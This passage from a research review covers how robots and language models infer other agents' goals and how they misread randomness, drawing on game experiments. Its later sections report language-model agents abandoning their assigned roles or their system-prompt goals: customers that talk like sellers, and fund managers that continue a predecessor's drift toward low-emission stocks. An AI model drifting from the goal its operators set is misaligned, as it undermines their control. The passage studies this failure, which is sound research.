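Low confidence can also be misleading. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. By the robot's measure, the optimal path was to lower the cup to the table at once and keep it there, so natural movements looked like noise. The robot had the right feature but a poor model of how people pursue it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of the person.

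### Acting or teaching

A robot may also be wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal person, who simply pursues her goal, with a pedagogic one, who chooses actions to inform the robot.

In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always walks on the grass to make the point. Suppose that the robot starts with even odds and sees somebody take the pavement:

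- If it assumes she is literal, the probability that the grass is forbidden rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%.
- If it assumes she is teaching, the probability rises to 100%, because a teacher would have used the grass if she could.

If the person was just walking home, the robot that assumes she is teaching has read a message into her route that isn't there, much as a Hanabi player can with a random hint. Both robots would guess that the grass is forbidden, but the literal robot assigns a one-in-three chance to being wrong, so it has a reason to ask. If she was teaching, the literal robot's guess is right, but its confidence is too low.

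Milli and Dragan proved that over-reading is the worse mismatch in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The four possible pairs rank as follows, and each does at least as well as the one below it:

1. A teacher with a robot that expects teaching.
2. A teacher with a literal robot.
3. A literal person with a literal robot.
4. A literal person with a robot that expects teaching.

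The proof has three steps. Pair 1 does at least as well as pair 2 because a robot that expects teaching is, by definition, the best partner for a teacher. Pair 2 does at least as well as pair 3 because teaching a literal robot must work at least as well as ignoring it to count as teaching. Pair 3 does at least as well as pair 4 because a literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

The literal robot therefore has the better worst case. However, the ranking does not show how large the differences are, so it is not enough to decide which robot to build. If most people teach, and a robot gains a lot by expecting them to, that gain may outweigh its losses with the few who do not.

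The researchers checked this with data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people steered through grids towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules for the robot to infer. Some participants only collected points. Others knew that a learner would see their path and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

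As predicted, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But even with teachers, the literal robot did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching, though the difference was not significant. The robot that expected teaching did better with simulated teachers, so the real teachers must have differed from the model.

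One difference was that many of the teachers did not teach consistently. The teaching model fit only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the literal group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. Inconsistent teaching explains only part of the result, since the robot that expected teaching would still have been ahead at 90%.

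Giving that robot a model that predicted teachers' actions better did not help it. Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts people's actions better can even be worse at inferring their goals. Suppose a person with goal A or goal B can take either an ambiguous action or one that reveals the goal. In nine observations, the ambiguous action comes from A once and from B twice. One model exaggerates how often B leads to the ambiguous action, so it predicts the nine actions less well than a rival that considers the ambiguous action equally likely under both goals. But the exaggeration makes the model favour B when it sees the ambiguous action, which is right two times in three. It therefore gives the true goals a joint probability of 4/27, or 14.8%, against 12.5% for the rival.

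### Mistakes with a pattern

People sometimes lock themselves out of their houses, even though the noisily rational model assumes that such serious mistakes are very rare. They usually do it by taking a series of sensible steps without thinking far enough ahead.

No single value of β describes a person who makes small and large mistakes equally often. Suppose that 5% of the time she makes a slip that loses one unit of reward. This implies a β of about 2.9, at which she would practically never make a blunder that loses 20 units. For the blunder to have a 5% chance as well, β would have to fall to about 0.15, which would raise the predicted chance of the small slip to 46%.

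Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, modelled an agent with three sources of error. The agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. It plans only a limited number of steps ahead, then acts and plans again. And it occasionally takes an action it did not intend. An observer using this model infers the agent's goal by Bayes' rule.

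In one puzzle, an agent collects a coloured gem from a maze with locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses its only key on the first door without collecting the two others it could have reached, and gets stuck at the second. People who watched recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the agent opened the first door, even though the agent could no longer reach it. The noisily rational model assumed that the agent had planned the whole route, so it treated the mistake as evidence of a different goal, lowering the probability of the red gem and favouring a yellow one that needed no key.

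The same error appears in a second task, where an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "pear" but produces "paer". People still thought the agent wanted to spell "pear". The noisily rational model gave higher probability to words such as "reap", which the agent could reach from "paer" in fewer moves.

Across 16 sequences in each task, the full model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with 18 people's judgements about the gems and at 0.86 with 27 people's judgements about the words. The noisily rational model did slightly better when an agent in the maze took a few false steps. It also did well on planning mistakes in the word task, perhaps because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, which looked like random slips. A simple noise model therefore seems adequate for small errors that the agent soon corrects.

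These correlations measure agreement with people, not accuracy, and people could share a bias. People also did not need to notice a mistake to allow for it. When Alanqary and colleagues asked about individual sequences in the word task, 70% of participants noticed that something had gone wrong, but they correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time.

A robot that estimates β would probably lose confidence and learn little from the locked-out agent. That is safer than inferring the wrong goal, but it wastes evidence that a better model of mistakes could use.

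### Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from irrationality

If errors can have any structure, the robot could explain any behaviour as a failed attempt to do something else. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In their model, the robot sees only a person's actions. These come from a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions.

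Suppose the woman always presses the arm down. At least three descriptions fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The cup low | Always takes the best action | Presses down |
| The cup high | Always takes the worst action | Presses down |
| Nothing in particular | Presses down whatever she wants | Presses down |

Observing a person for longer will not settle what she wants, because each competing description of her goals and planning can be extended to fit everything she would do in every situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. General tests of whether behaviour has a goal do not identify the goal either, since a mouse that always avoids the cheese can score as high as one that always seeks it.

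Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that if a robot makes no assumptions about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function remains possible under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. This is a worst case, and a robot with sensible assumptions may do better.

Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. The researchers measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and showed that this does not single out the sensible one. Given the shortest program for any reward and planner that fit the woman's behaviour, a few extra lines can run the planner to obtain her complete pattern of behaviour, and a few more can turn that pattern into "she does this whatever she wants". This empty explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest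 one. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so "wants it low and chooses well" and "wants it high and chooses badly" are about equally simple.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these operations are short. The researchers also conjecture that the true description is considerably longer than the empty one, because it has to specify all of a person's biases and their strengths. They support this with informal arguments, for example that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational. Even if the conjecture were false, choosing the simplest description would still not distinguish a preference from its opposite.

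An assumption about how people's actions relate to their wants can settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they define what counts as reasonable behaviour and cannot come from observation alone. One example is noisy rationality with β above zero, which makes better actions more likely than worse ones and so rules out the woman who always does the opposite of what she wants. In their model, Alanqary and colleagues instead assume that people err by confusing similar goals, planning too briefly or slipping. People agree a fair amount about each other's mistakes, so they presumably share assumptions of this kind.

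This also limits what researchers can conclude about over-attribution in robots that learn from people. A person has no program that researchers can inspect to find the goal, so they must either assign the person a goal, as Bobu and colleagues did, or make an assumption about how rational the person is.

Evidence about how a person reaches her decisions may reduce the need for assumptions. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and stays in against Bob, who is playing with great confidence. Her move is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win his money and be relying on her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether it stays in when its estimated chance of winning is above or below one half. Even then, the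 observer would have to assume that the number labelled as the chance of winning really is the program's estimate of that chance.

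## Language models predicting an opponent's moves

An experimenter can ask a language model what it expects its opponent to do, whereas it can be hard to tell which number inside a poker program is its estimate of winning. If the opponent is a program, the experimenter also knows the right answer. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used this method in *Beyond Successful Play* to test whether models that play well also predict their opponents' moves well.

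The game is hide-and-seek with two hiding places. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose a place at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse. A player that chooses at random scores 0 on average.

The opponents included k-ToM agents (the recursive Bayesian programs that Devaine and colleagues had tested on people) and three simpler programs. One chose at random with a fixed bias towards one place, one learned from its rewards, and one used win-stay/lose-shift, repeating its choice after a win and switching after a loss. The language models were given the history of play but not the kind of opponent they faced.

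### Worse than always saying 50%

The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability the model gave to the opponent's next choice and the program's true probability. They compared the average score with that of a constant 50% forecast, which assumes no pattern.

A model can do worse than this constant only by predicting a pattern. If the true probability is 0.5 + d and the forecast is 0.5 + f, the forecast's error is (f − d)² and the constant's is d². The forecast is worse if it falls on the wrong side of 0.5, or if it falls on the right side but is more than twice as far from 0.5 as the true probability. The three forecasts below have the same error for different reasons.

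| True probability of "left" | Forecast | Error | Error of constant 50% | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.09 | 0 | The model sees a pattern in pure chance |
| 60% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 | It exaggerates a real tendency |
| 70% | 40% | 0.09 | 0.04 | It misses the real tendency and predicts another |

The average error alone does not show which of these happened. Even in the first case, the model may have inferred a habit rather than a goal, so a large error is at most indirect evidence that it over-attributed intent.

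Xie and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on six recorded histories of ten rounds each. Its error was 0.168 before extra training and 0.131 after training on examples of good play. A constant prediction had an error of only 0.052.

The square roots of these figures are easier to interpret. The opponents' true probabilities were typically about 23 percentage points away from 50%, so there was a good deal of structure to find. The untrained model's forecasts were typically 41 points from the truth, and the trained model's were 36 points from it. An error of 41 points means that the untrained model's forecasts were typically at least 18 points from 50%, or about 34 points if they were unrelated to the opponents' real tendencies.

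The model therefore predicted patterns with some confidence, but they were mostly the wrong ones. All six histories came from recursive opponents, not random ones, and within matches the forecasts tended to fall when the true probability rose. This suggests that the model misinterpreted real patterns rather than finding patterns in chance, although six matches are too few to be sure.

In this test, the researchers compared the model's probabilities of answering "0" and "1" instead of asking it for a percentage. A model biased toward one digit would look confident about its opponent, so the forecasts may not have been beliefs about the opponent.

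The same training had improved the model's play against the most sophisticated opponent in its training set. A model can play this game well and still forecast poorly, because a forecast of 51% leads to the same choice as one of 99%.

GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had a related difficulty. In 24 other matches, the researchers asked it what the opponent expected it to do. Its answers were typically 16 points off, with an error of 0.027, whereas always answering 50% would have given an error of 0.013. The opponents' true expectations were typically only about 11 points from even, so there was much less structure to predict than in Qwen's test. Xie and colleagues point out that such reports can rise and fall with the truth and still have a larger error than a constant. This would happen if the model exaggerated weak but real expectations.

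GPT-5.4 was weak at working out the opponent's expectation from the history, but it could use the correct expectation when it had it. It made the best choice in 36 of 54 decisions with its own estimate, and in 52 when the researchers replaced that estimate with the true one.

A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained directly on the opponents' probabilities showed the same gap. Its error was 0.012 when given the opponent's type and settings and 0.052 when given only the history. Further training on examples, half of which omitted the type and settings, reduced the history-only error to 0.034. Predictions improved for the two deeper kinds of recursive opponent but got worse for the simplest kind, 0-ToM.

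### Asking for the opponent's strategy first

Xie and colleagues also tested whether models play better if they first describe their opponent. In the structured format, the model had to estimate the opponent's strategy, predict the opponent's next choice and state its own best reply before choosing, whereas in the other format it only chose.

Against a win-stay/lose-shift opponent, the structured format lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider, so it lost 13 to 16 more rounds out of 50. The same format raised GPT-5.4's score as hider against a 2-ToM opponent by 9.0 points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1). GPT-5.4's gain of 1.7 points as seeker could be chance.

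One explanation is that Qwen looked for a sophisticated plan in an opponent that had none. A player does not need to understand win-stay/lose-shift to beat it. Suppose the model is the seeker and has just chosen left:

- If the opponent also chose left, it lost, so it now switches to right.
- If the opponent chose right, it won, so it now stays with right.

In both cases, the seeker wins by switching to right. The same reasoning works for a hider, so a player that alternates between the two places wins every round after the first. In one set of 20 matches against this opponent, Qwen2.5-72B scored 48 every time, which is what a player gets by losing the first round and then alternating. If the 32B model had a similar habit, having to name a strategy could have disrupted it.

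However, this comparison has several confounds:

- The two sets of Qwen matches came from separate earlier runs, which may have differed in their prompts, software and limits on the length of answers.
- One version of the structured prompt asked a model that was itself the hider to predict the opponent's next "hiding action".
- The format asked for four things at once, so the strategy estimate may not have been what did the damage.
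- The gain came from a different model playing a different opponent.

The confusing wording concerned only hiders, so it cannot explain the seeker's loss. Two other results suggest that simple opponents do not pose a special problem. Qwen2.5-7B did worse as seeker with the structured format against all six kinds of opponent, including the recursive ones. Gemma 4 with reasoning mode on scored 43.9 points as hider against win-stay/lose-shift, so extended reasoning does not always hurt performance against a simple rule.

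A model may also describe its opponent reasonably and then respond wrongly. A seeker should go where it predicts the opponent will be. In a separate set of matches against a 2-ToM opponent, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B playing as seeker named its predicted location as its best choice in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. As hider, it gave the right reply to its own prediction 959 times. Bad replies therefore contributed to the seeker's losses in those matches, whatever its predictions were.

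The large drop for Qwen2.5-32B is therefore good evidence that a language model can play much worse when asked to model its opponent, but weak evidence that Qwen2.5-32B attributed too much strategy to its opponent.

### Scores against a biased random program

A program that moves at random has no strategy for a model to infer beyond the bias in its moves. In their appendix, Xie and colleagues report scores against such a program for a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained by reinforcement learning. The program was one of the model's training opponents.

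| Training updates | 100 | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As seeker | +7.9 | +10.1 | +8.5 |
| As hider | +5.5 | +6.4 | +8.9 |

The model clearly exploited some of the bias, but how much it missed depends on the size of the bias, which the paper does not give. Against a program that chooses one place 58% of the time, the best policy is to bet on that place in every round, which earns 8 points on average. Against a program with a 70% bias, the same policy would earn 20 points, but a player that bet on the common place in only 70% of rounds, perhaps because it was looking for a pattern in the exceptions, would average only 8. The same score could therefore come from a player that reads nothing into the randomness or from one that reads a good deal into it.

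The researchers left the random program out of their main forecast tests. Forecasts against it would distinguish the two players, because the first would give the same probability every round and the second would keep changing it.

### Better scores without better predictions

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied a milder form of the same prompt in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. Before each choice, the model had to predict what its opponent would do. In their inspection game, the model played an employee who could work or shirk, and a program played an employer who could inspect or not. The program learned from the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices would influence the employee. Each game lasted 150 rounds.

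| Model | Average payoff per round, standard prompt | With prediction first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

With the new prompt, all three models earned much more, but only GPT-4.1 predicted its opponent better than chance. Under the standard prompt, DeepSeek had worked in about 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 5%, and an employer that learns can easily exploit such a predictable employee. The new prompt raised these rates to 40% and 47%. Across all groups in the study, including people, those that switched moves more often also tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less predictable.

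Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of learning to the choices. With the standard prompt, a simple model of learning from rewards described DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 best, and no learning model described Gemini well. With the new prompt, DeepSeek was best described as a player that tracks its opponent's choices, and Gemini and GPT-4.1 were best described as players that also consider their own influence on the opponent. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards strategic mentalizing.

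The shift is hard to interpret, partly because Gemini was best described as a strategic player even though its predictions were worse than guessing. The description of the earlier behaviour is also doubtful, so it is weak evidence of how the models reasoned before the new prompt. When the researchers simulated the reward-learning model fitted to DeepSeek, it worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek itself worked in 1%.

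In a second game, rock-paper-scissors, opponents reasoned at three different depths. The new prompt did not significantly change DeepSeek's average score, but it halved the rate at which the score fell as opponents reasoned more deeply. If that decline is roughly linear, the prompt must have lowered DeepSeek's score by about 0.12 points a round against the simplest opponent and raised it by about as much against the most sophisticated.

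With the standard prompt, the fitted model that best described DeepSeek's choices was a player that adapts its depth of reasoning to its opponent. With the new prompt, it was a player that only counts the opponent's past choices. The new prompt therefore seems to have moved DeepSeek away from strategic mentalizing in this game, rather than making it overthink a simple opponent.

GPT-5, which the researchers tested only with the standard prompt, outscored people against opponents of every depth. According to the model fitted to its choices, it also identified its opponents' depth more accurately than people did, and was most accurate with the deepest opponents. None of the opponents chose purely at random, so the study does not show whether GPT-5 would have recognised one that did.

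### Beliefs that drift during a game

An agent that considers only purposeful explanations, and gives every new move its full weight, tends to become surer of one explanation the longer it watches a random partner. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested whether language models give every new move its full weight.

The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to read its estimate of the opponent's type, and also asked the model for its estimate directly. In one game, the opponent was one of two types, each choosing between actions A and B with its own fixed probabilities. They used Bayes' rule to calculate how much each move should change the odds between the two types, and correlated this with the change in the model's estimate.

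The models' internal estimates followed Bayes' rule fairly well in the early rounds, but by round 10 their correlation with it had fallen by more than half. In Llama 3.1 70B, the model examined most closely, the changes in these estimates were about the right size at first and later became too small. The estimates that models stated in words agreed less well with Bayes' rule at the start than the internal ones did, and they also got worse.

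Updating too little limits false certainty. If every move shifted the logarithm of the odds by only half as much as it should, the agent that earlier reached odds of 256 to 1 after 16 moves would reach only 16 to 1. The agent would still be much too confident if its partner was flipping a coin.

The same drift can preserve an early mistake. If a model gives full weight to three accidental defections at the start and half weight to later moves, its partner needs six acts of cooperation, instead of three, to cancel them. The model's memory may add to the problem. Sobotka and colleagues found that the opponent's first and most recent actions were the easiest to recover from Llama's internal activity, and those in the middle were the hardest. They did not test whether the first action had more influence on the model's decisions.

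The opponents in these games had no memory and did not respond to the model, but the standard prompt stated that all players wanted to maximise their payoff and might adapt over time. This gave the model some basis for interpreting the random choices as part of a plan. The students in the brain scanner had a similar reason to do so, because they believed they were playing a professional.

A model can also play badly against a random opponent without misreading it. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that choosing the best reply to each model's internal estimate of the opponent's moves would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. The estimates were mostly good enough to play better, but the models failed to act on them.

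### Reasons given for playing against a coin

Some of the most vivid examples of apparent over-attribution come from models' written explanations of their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments and collected almost 32,000 such explanations. One opponent, Random, cooperated or defected with equal probability whatever happened.

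In one game, an OpenAI model played against Random, a strategy that picks its moves by chance. Random had defected in eight of the last ten rounds, but the model wrote that its opponent had "shown some willingness to cooperate" and decided to cooperate to encourage it. This could not work, because Random doesn't respond to its opponent's moves. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperating with Random earns an average of 1.5 points a round, while defecting earns 3. Payne and Alloui-Cros call the model's reasoning futile.

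The model could not establish this with certainty, because it saw a short history and was not told that its opponent might be random. We can't judge whether it attributed more intent than the evidence supported without knowing what probability it assigned to a random opponent. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, described Random more cautiously, as sometimes cooperating and sometimes defecting, though it still called this a strategy.

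Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reach their decisions through these explanations. They found, for example, that after a defection OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when their explanation discussed the opponent's strategy, and never when it did not. But the history of the game could have caused both the explanation and the choice, since a model that is about to retaliate will naturally mention what its opponent did.

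In the same explanation, Claude counted two acts of cooperation by Random but then claimed to have exploited its cooperation three times in the last four rounds. Xie and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model writes before a choice can agree with that choice without having caused it. Sobotka and colleagues found that a model's stated beliefs were usually less accurate than those they could read from its internal activity. A written explanation is therefore weak evidence of what a model believed, and even weaker evidence of why it acted.

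The models' moves do not settle the question either. In one tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros put the Random strategy back whenever selection would have eliminated it. In that tournament, Google's Gemini cooperated again 11.0% of the time after a partner had exploited its cooperation, up from 3.4% in the comparable tournament. OpenAI's model did so 23.4% of the time, up from 15.5%. The researchers suggest that Gemini learned to forgive random defections. But the models saw only the history of their current match, so they could not have learned that the tournament as a whole was noisy. The percentages also cover all opponents, not just Random, and each tournament ran only once.

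### Tests that are still missing

Several other experiments pair language models with a random player. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes ten-round games against a random player, measuring average payoff and cooperation rate. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a similar design with GPT-5.2 and three other models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a random player among 13 fixed opponents used as reference points for comparing the models' behaviour.

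Moves flipped by noise have received less attention. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), noise flipped 10% of moves in some matches. However, the language models had written their strategies in advance as instructions, which the researchers converted into computer code. The models never saw a flipped move during play, so they could not misread one.

None of these experiments measures how much intent a model attributes to a random partner or an accidental move. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube come closer, since they tracked the probability a model gave to one type of opponent and included a coin-flipping player among its opponents. The probability the model gave to purposeful types when it faced the coin-flipper would measure this directly. The clearest case so far in actual play comes from Hayler and colleagues' signalling game, where a model treated its partner's uninformative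 light as a message.

Outside games, *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) applies a psychological test that scores attributed intention. Models describe short animations of two triangles, with each animation shown as a grid of still frames. In some, one triangle persuades or deceives the other, and in others, both drift about independently. The main score covers only the animations with a social story, so a model that attributed intentions to every animation would do well. Descriptions of the drifting triangles would reveal this over-attribution, although they would show how a model interprets a scene it watches rather than a partner it plays with.

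Xie and colleagues' method could fill the gap with little change. If the opponent chose its moves by flipping a fair coin, a constant forecast of 50% would have no error, so any error in a model's forecasts would come from inferring a pattern that was not there. Asking the model how likely the opponent was to respond to the model's moves would then help show whether it had imagined a habit or an intention.

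## Agents that lose their own role or goal during interaction

An agent can misread its partner's goal without losing track of its own. A misreading weakens the agent's ability to track its own role or keep its own goal only if the agent confuses its goal with the one it attributes to its partner, or replaces its goal with that one. This seems most likely when the agent uses the same network to pursue its own goal and to infer its partner's.

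*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) presents Self Other-Modeling, a method in which an agent interprets a partner's move by inferring what its own goal would have been if it had made that move.

### One network, two goals

The network has one input for the goal of the player who is moving and another for the goal of the other player. The agent uses it as follows:

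1. It chooses its own move. It enters its own goal as the mover's goal and its current guess about the partner as the other player's goal.
2. After the partner moves, it runs the same network from the partner's position and swaps the two inputs, so the guess now stands where its own goal stood before.
3. It compares the network's prediction with the partner's actual move and adjusts the guess to make that move more probable. In most of the experiments, it made ten such adjustments per move.
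4. It picks the goal that now scores highest and uses it as the guess for its next move.

The two goals stay separate because only the guess changes in step 3. The agent's own goal is fixed for the whole game, and the network's weights change only afterwards, in response to the agent's own rewards. A wrong guess can therefore lead to a bad move, but it cannot change the agent's own goal.

The swap overstates what the partner knows, because in step 2 the agent enters its real goal as if the partner knew it, even though the partner has only a guess.

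The researchers tested the method in three small grid games. In one of them, two players collect coins of three colours. Each has a colour that the other player doesn't know, and both receive the same reward:

reward = (coins of one player's colour)² + (coins of the other's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

Agents using the method collected more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Agents that only predicted their partner's moves were right about half the time, but collected the two colours equally often. Across the three types of game, agents using the method settled on their partner's true goal and kept to it until the end in roughly 60% to 80% of games.

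Raileanu and colleagues did not test a random partner, but their method has no option for "no goal", so the agent would always infer a goal for such a partner. Its guess might keep changing, and it would act on each guess as if it were certain.

Suppose the agent's colour is orange and its partner's is either blue or red, but the partner moves at random. The partner's moves carry no information about its colour, so a guess of blue is right half the time. If the agent collects three orange coins and three blue ones, and the partner collects none, the reward is 9 + 9 = 18 when the guess is right and 9 − 9 = 0 when it is wrong. The average is 9, the same as for the three orange coins alone. Collecting the blue coins wastes some of the agent's ten moves, but its goal is still to collect orange.

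In another game, a player can reach its goal only through a door that stays open while the other player sits on a switch. The player on the switch should ignore its own goal. If it infers a destination from the moves of a partner that acts at random, it may hold the door open even though the partner isn't trying to go through. An observer who saw only its moves might conclude it had lost its goal, even though the goal is still in the network's input.

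### Customers that talk like sellers

A language model receives the instructions that set its goal in the same sequence of text as its own earlier messages and its partner's. Labels mark where each part came from.

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied negotiations between two such agents. One played a customer and the other a seller, each with private instructions, its own tools and a score to maximise. They paired 22 versions of the customer with three of the seller, giving 66 configurations, and collected more than 2,500 conversations about hotel bookings, car sales and industrial supplies, with medical consultations for comparison.

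Echoing occurs when an agent abandons its assigned role and takes on its partner's. In one hotel booking, the hotel confirmed a room for a Mr Smith at $140. The customer agent then confirmed the same room back to the hotel and added that the hotel looked forward to welcoming Mr Smith.

The rate depended heavily on the customer's model. It was about 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 2% to 10% for GPT-5, depending on the type of negotiation. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that did not, and more reasoning effort made no difference. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

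The measured rates of echoing also depend on which model judges the conversations. GPT-4o's judgments agreed with those of human reviewers on 91.1% of the 150 conversations the reviewers checked. But in a comparison of judges, GPT-4.1 detected echoing in 46.2% of conversations and GPT-4o in 28.0%.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so the typical lapse came near the end, when the two sides were closing the deal. By then the customer has just read many confirmations and thanks from the seller. Shekkizhar and colleagues take this timing as a sign that longer conversations make it harder for an agent to keep its role, but the stage of the negotiation may matter as much as its length.

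An agent can lose its role but still pursue its goal. In one car sale, the dealer asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a camera. The customer agent replied as if it were the seller, offering to "include" the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer accepted, so the customer paid $1,000 less than the dealer had asked for. In another conversation, a purchasing agent seems to have lost both its role and its goal. When the supplier could not find a battery cell in its catalogue, the purchasing agent wrote a full sales offer for 100,000 of the cells.

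The best remedy was to make each agent state its role in a separate field whenever it sent a message, which reduced echoing to 9%. The researchers tested this on 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. They had to leave out the Gemini models for technical reasons, so the 9% is not comparable with the 70%, which came from a Gemini model.

Another remedy backfired. Every few turns, the researchers added a reminder of the agent's role to the end of one of its own earlier messages. One customer agent kept talking like a hotel clerk and then copied the reminder, including its heading, into its next message.

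### Knowing who said what

Clearer labels may prevent some of these lapses. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) simulated conversations between an adviser and a client with an assigned personality. Normally, the client received the conversation history in a standard format. In the alternative version, a program relabelled every message as "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the agent about to speak, without changing the messages' wording or order.

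Human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations in the standard format, depending on the models, and in none of those with the new labels. An automated judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, which is another reason to be careful with rates that come from a judge alone.

The labels had less effect on persona drift, a gradual change in the character an agent is playing. Luo and Laban asked the client about its concerns, emotions and motives before and during the conversation, and measured how much its answers changed. Relabelling reduced the drift in eight of nine comparisons, but some of the reductions were very small.

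This suggests that many of the clients had lost track of which messages were their own, which can happen without any mistake about what the partner wants. But labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations already received their own messages under a separate label.

### Goals inherited from a record

An agent can also drift from its goal when its own history is the main influence. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, told the model to maximise profit. Emails and news reports then pressed it to invest in companies with low emissions instead. The drift score at each step was

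drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profitable stocks − money in low-emission stocks) / total budget

If the agent has invested 70% of its budget in profitable stocks and 30% in others, its drift is 0.3. Drift ranges from 0, when the agent fully follows its assigned goal, to 1, when it completely abandons that goal.

Without intervention, drift stayed close to zero for 30 steps in all the newer models. Only GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted. The researchers then gave the newer models a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps. Several kept drifting in the same direction.

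Two further tests help explain why. In one, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. To follow the new prompt, the model had to act against its own earlier behaviour. In the other, the researchers put the profit goal in the system prompt and a request for low emissions in a user message.

| Model | After taking over a drifting record | Adopts a new goal against its own record | Follows the system prompt over the user |
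|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the goal | Reliably | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Returns to the goal | Reliably | Always |
| Qwen3-235B | Continues the drift | Fails consistently | More often than the models below |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continues the drift | Reliably | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Recognises the goal but pursues it poorly | Usually | More often than without reasoning |

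The most revealing case is Qwen3-235B, which resisted a direct request from the user fairly well but followed old records, whether another model's or its own. A tendency to please whoever is speaking would not produce this pattern. The model could also fail the test on its own record without misreading a partner, because the earlier trades it kept following were its own.

Some of the drift may have been inertia or a misunderstanding of the instructions. In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini pursued a temporary goal of low emissions for 32 steps and was then supposed to switch to profit. Of the models that took over from it ten steps later, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the old ones. In the simpler test, GPT-5-mini recovered fully from the record only after it was told explicitly that the budget included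 shares it already held.

The effect also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which models were assigned to treat insured patients first but were pressured to treat the sickest first. Most models given GPT-4o-mini's record in this setting returned to the assigned goal. However, Menon and colleagues tested only five random variations of the emergency room and ten of the stock-market simulation.

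### Agents that rewrite their own description

Identity drift can also mean that an agent deliberately revises its account of itself. To record such revisions, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MICROVERSE*, placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where an agent dies if it runs out of water. Each agent had a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, stored as a fixed original and an editable copy. Once an agent had collected enough important memories, it saw both versions and could revise the copy.

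In nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Ng and colleagues warn that these additions do not show self-knowledge or a lasting change of values. The prompt asked the agents to compare two descriptions of themselves, which may have suggested that they should have changed. Many agents also died before they could revise anything.

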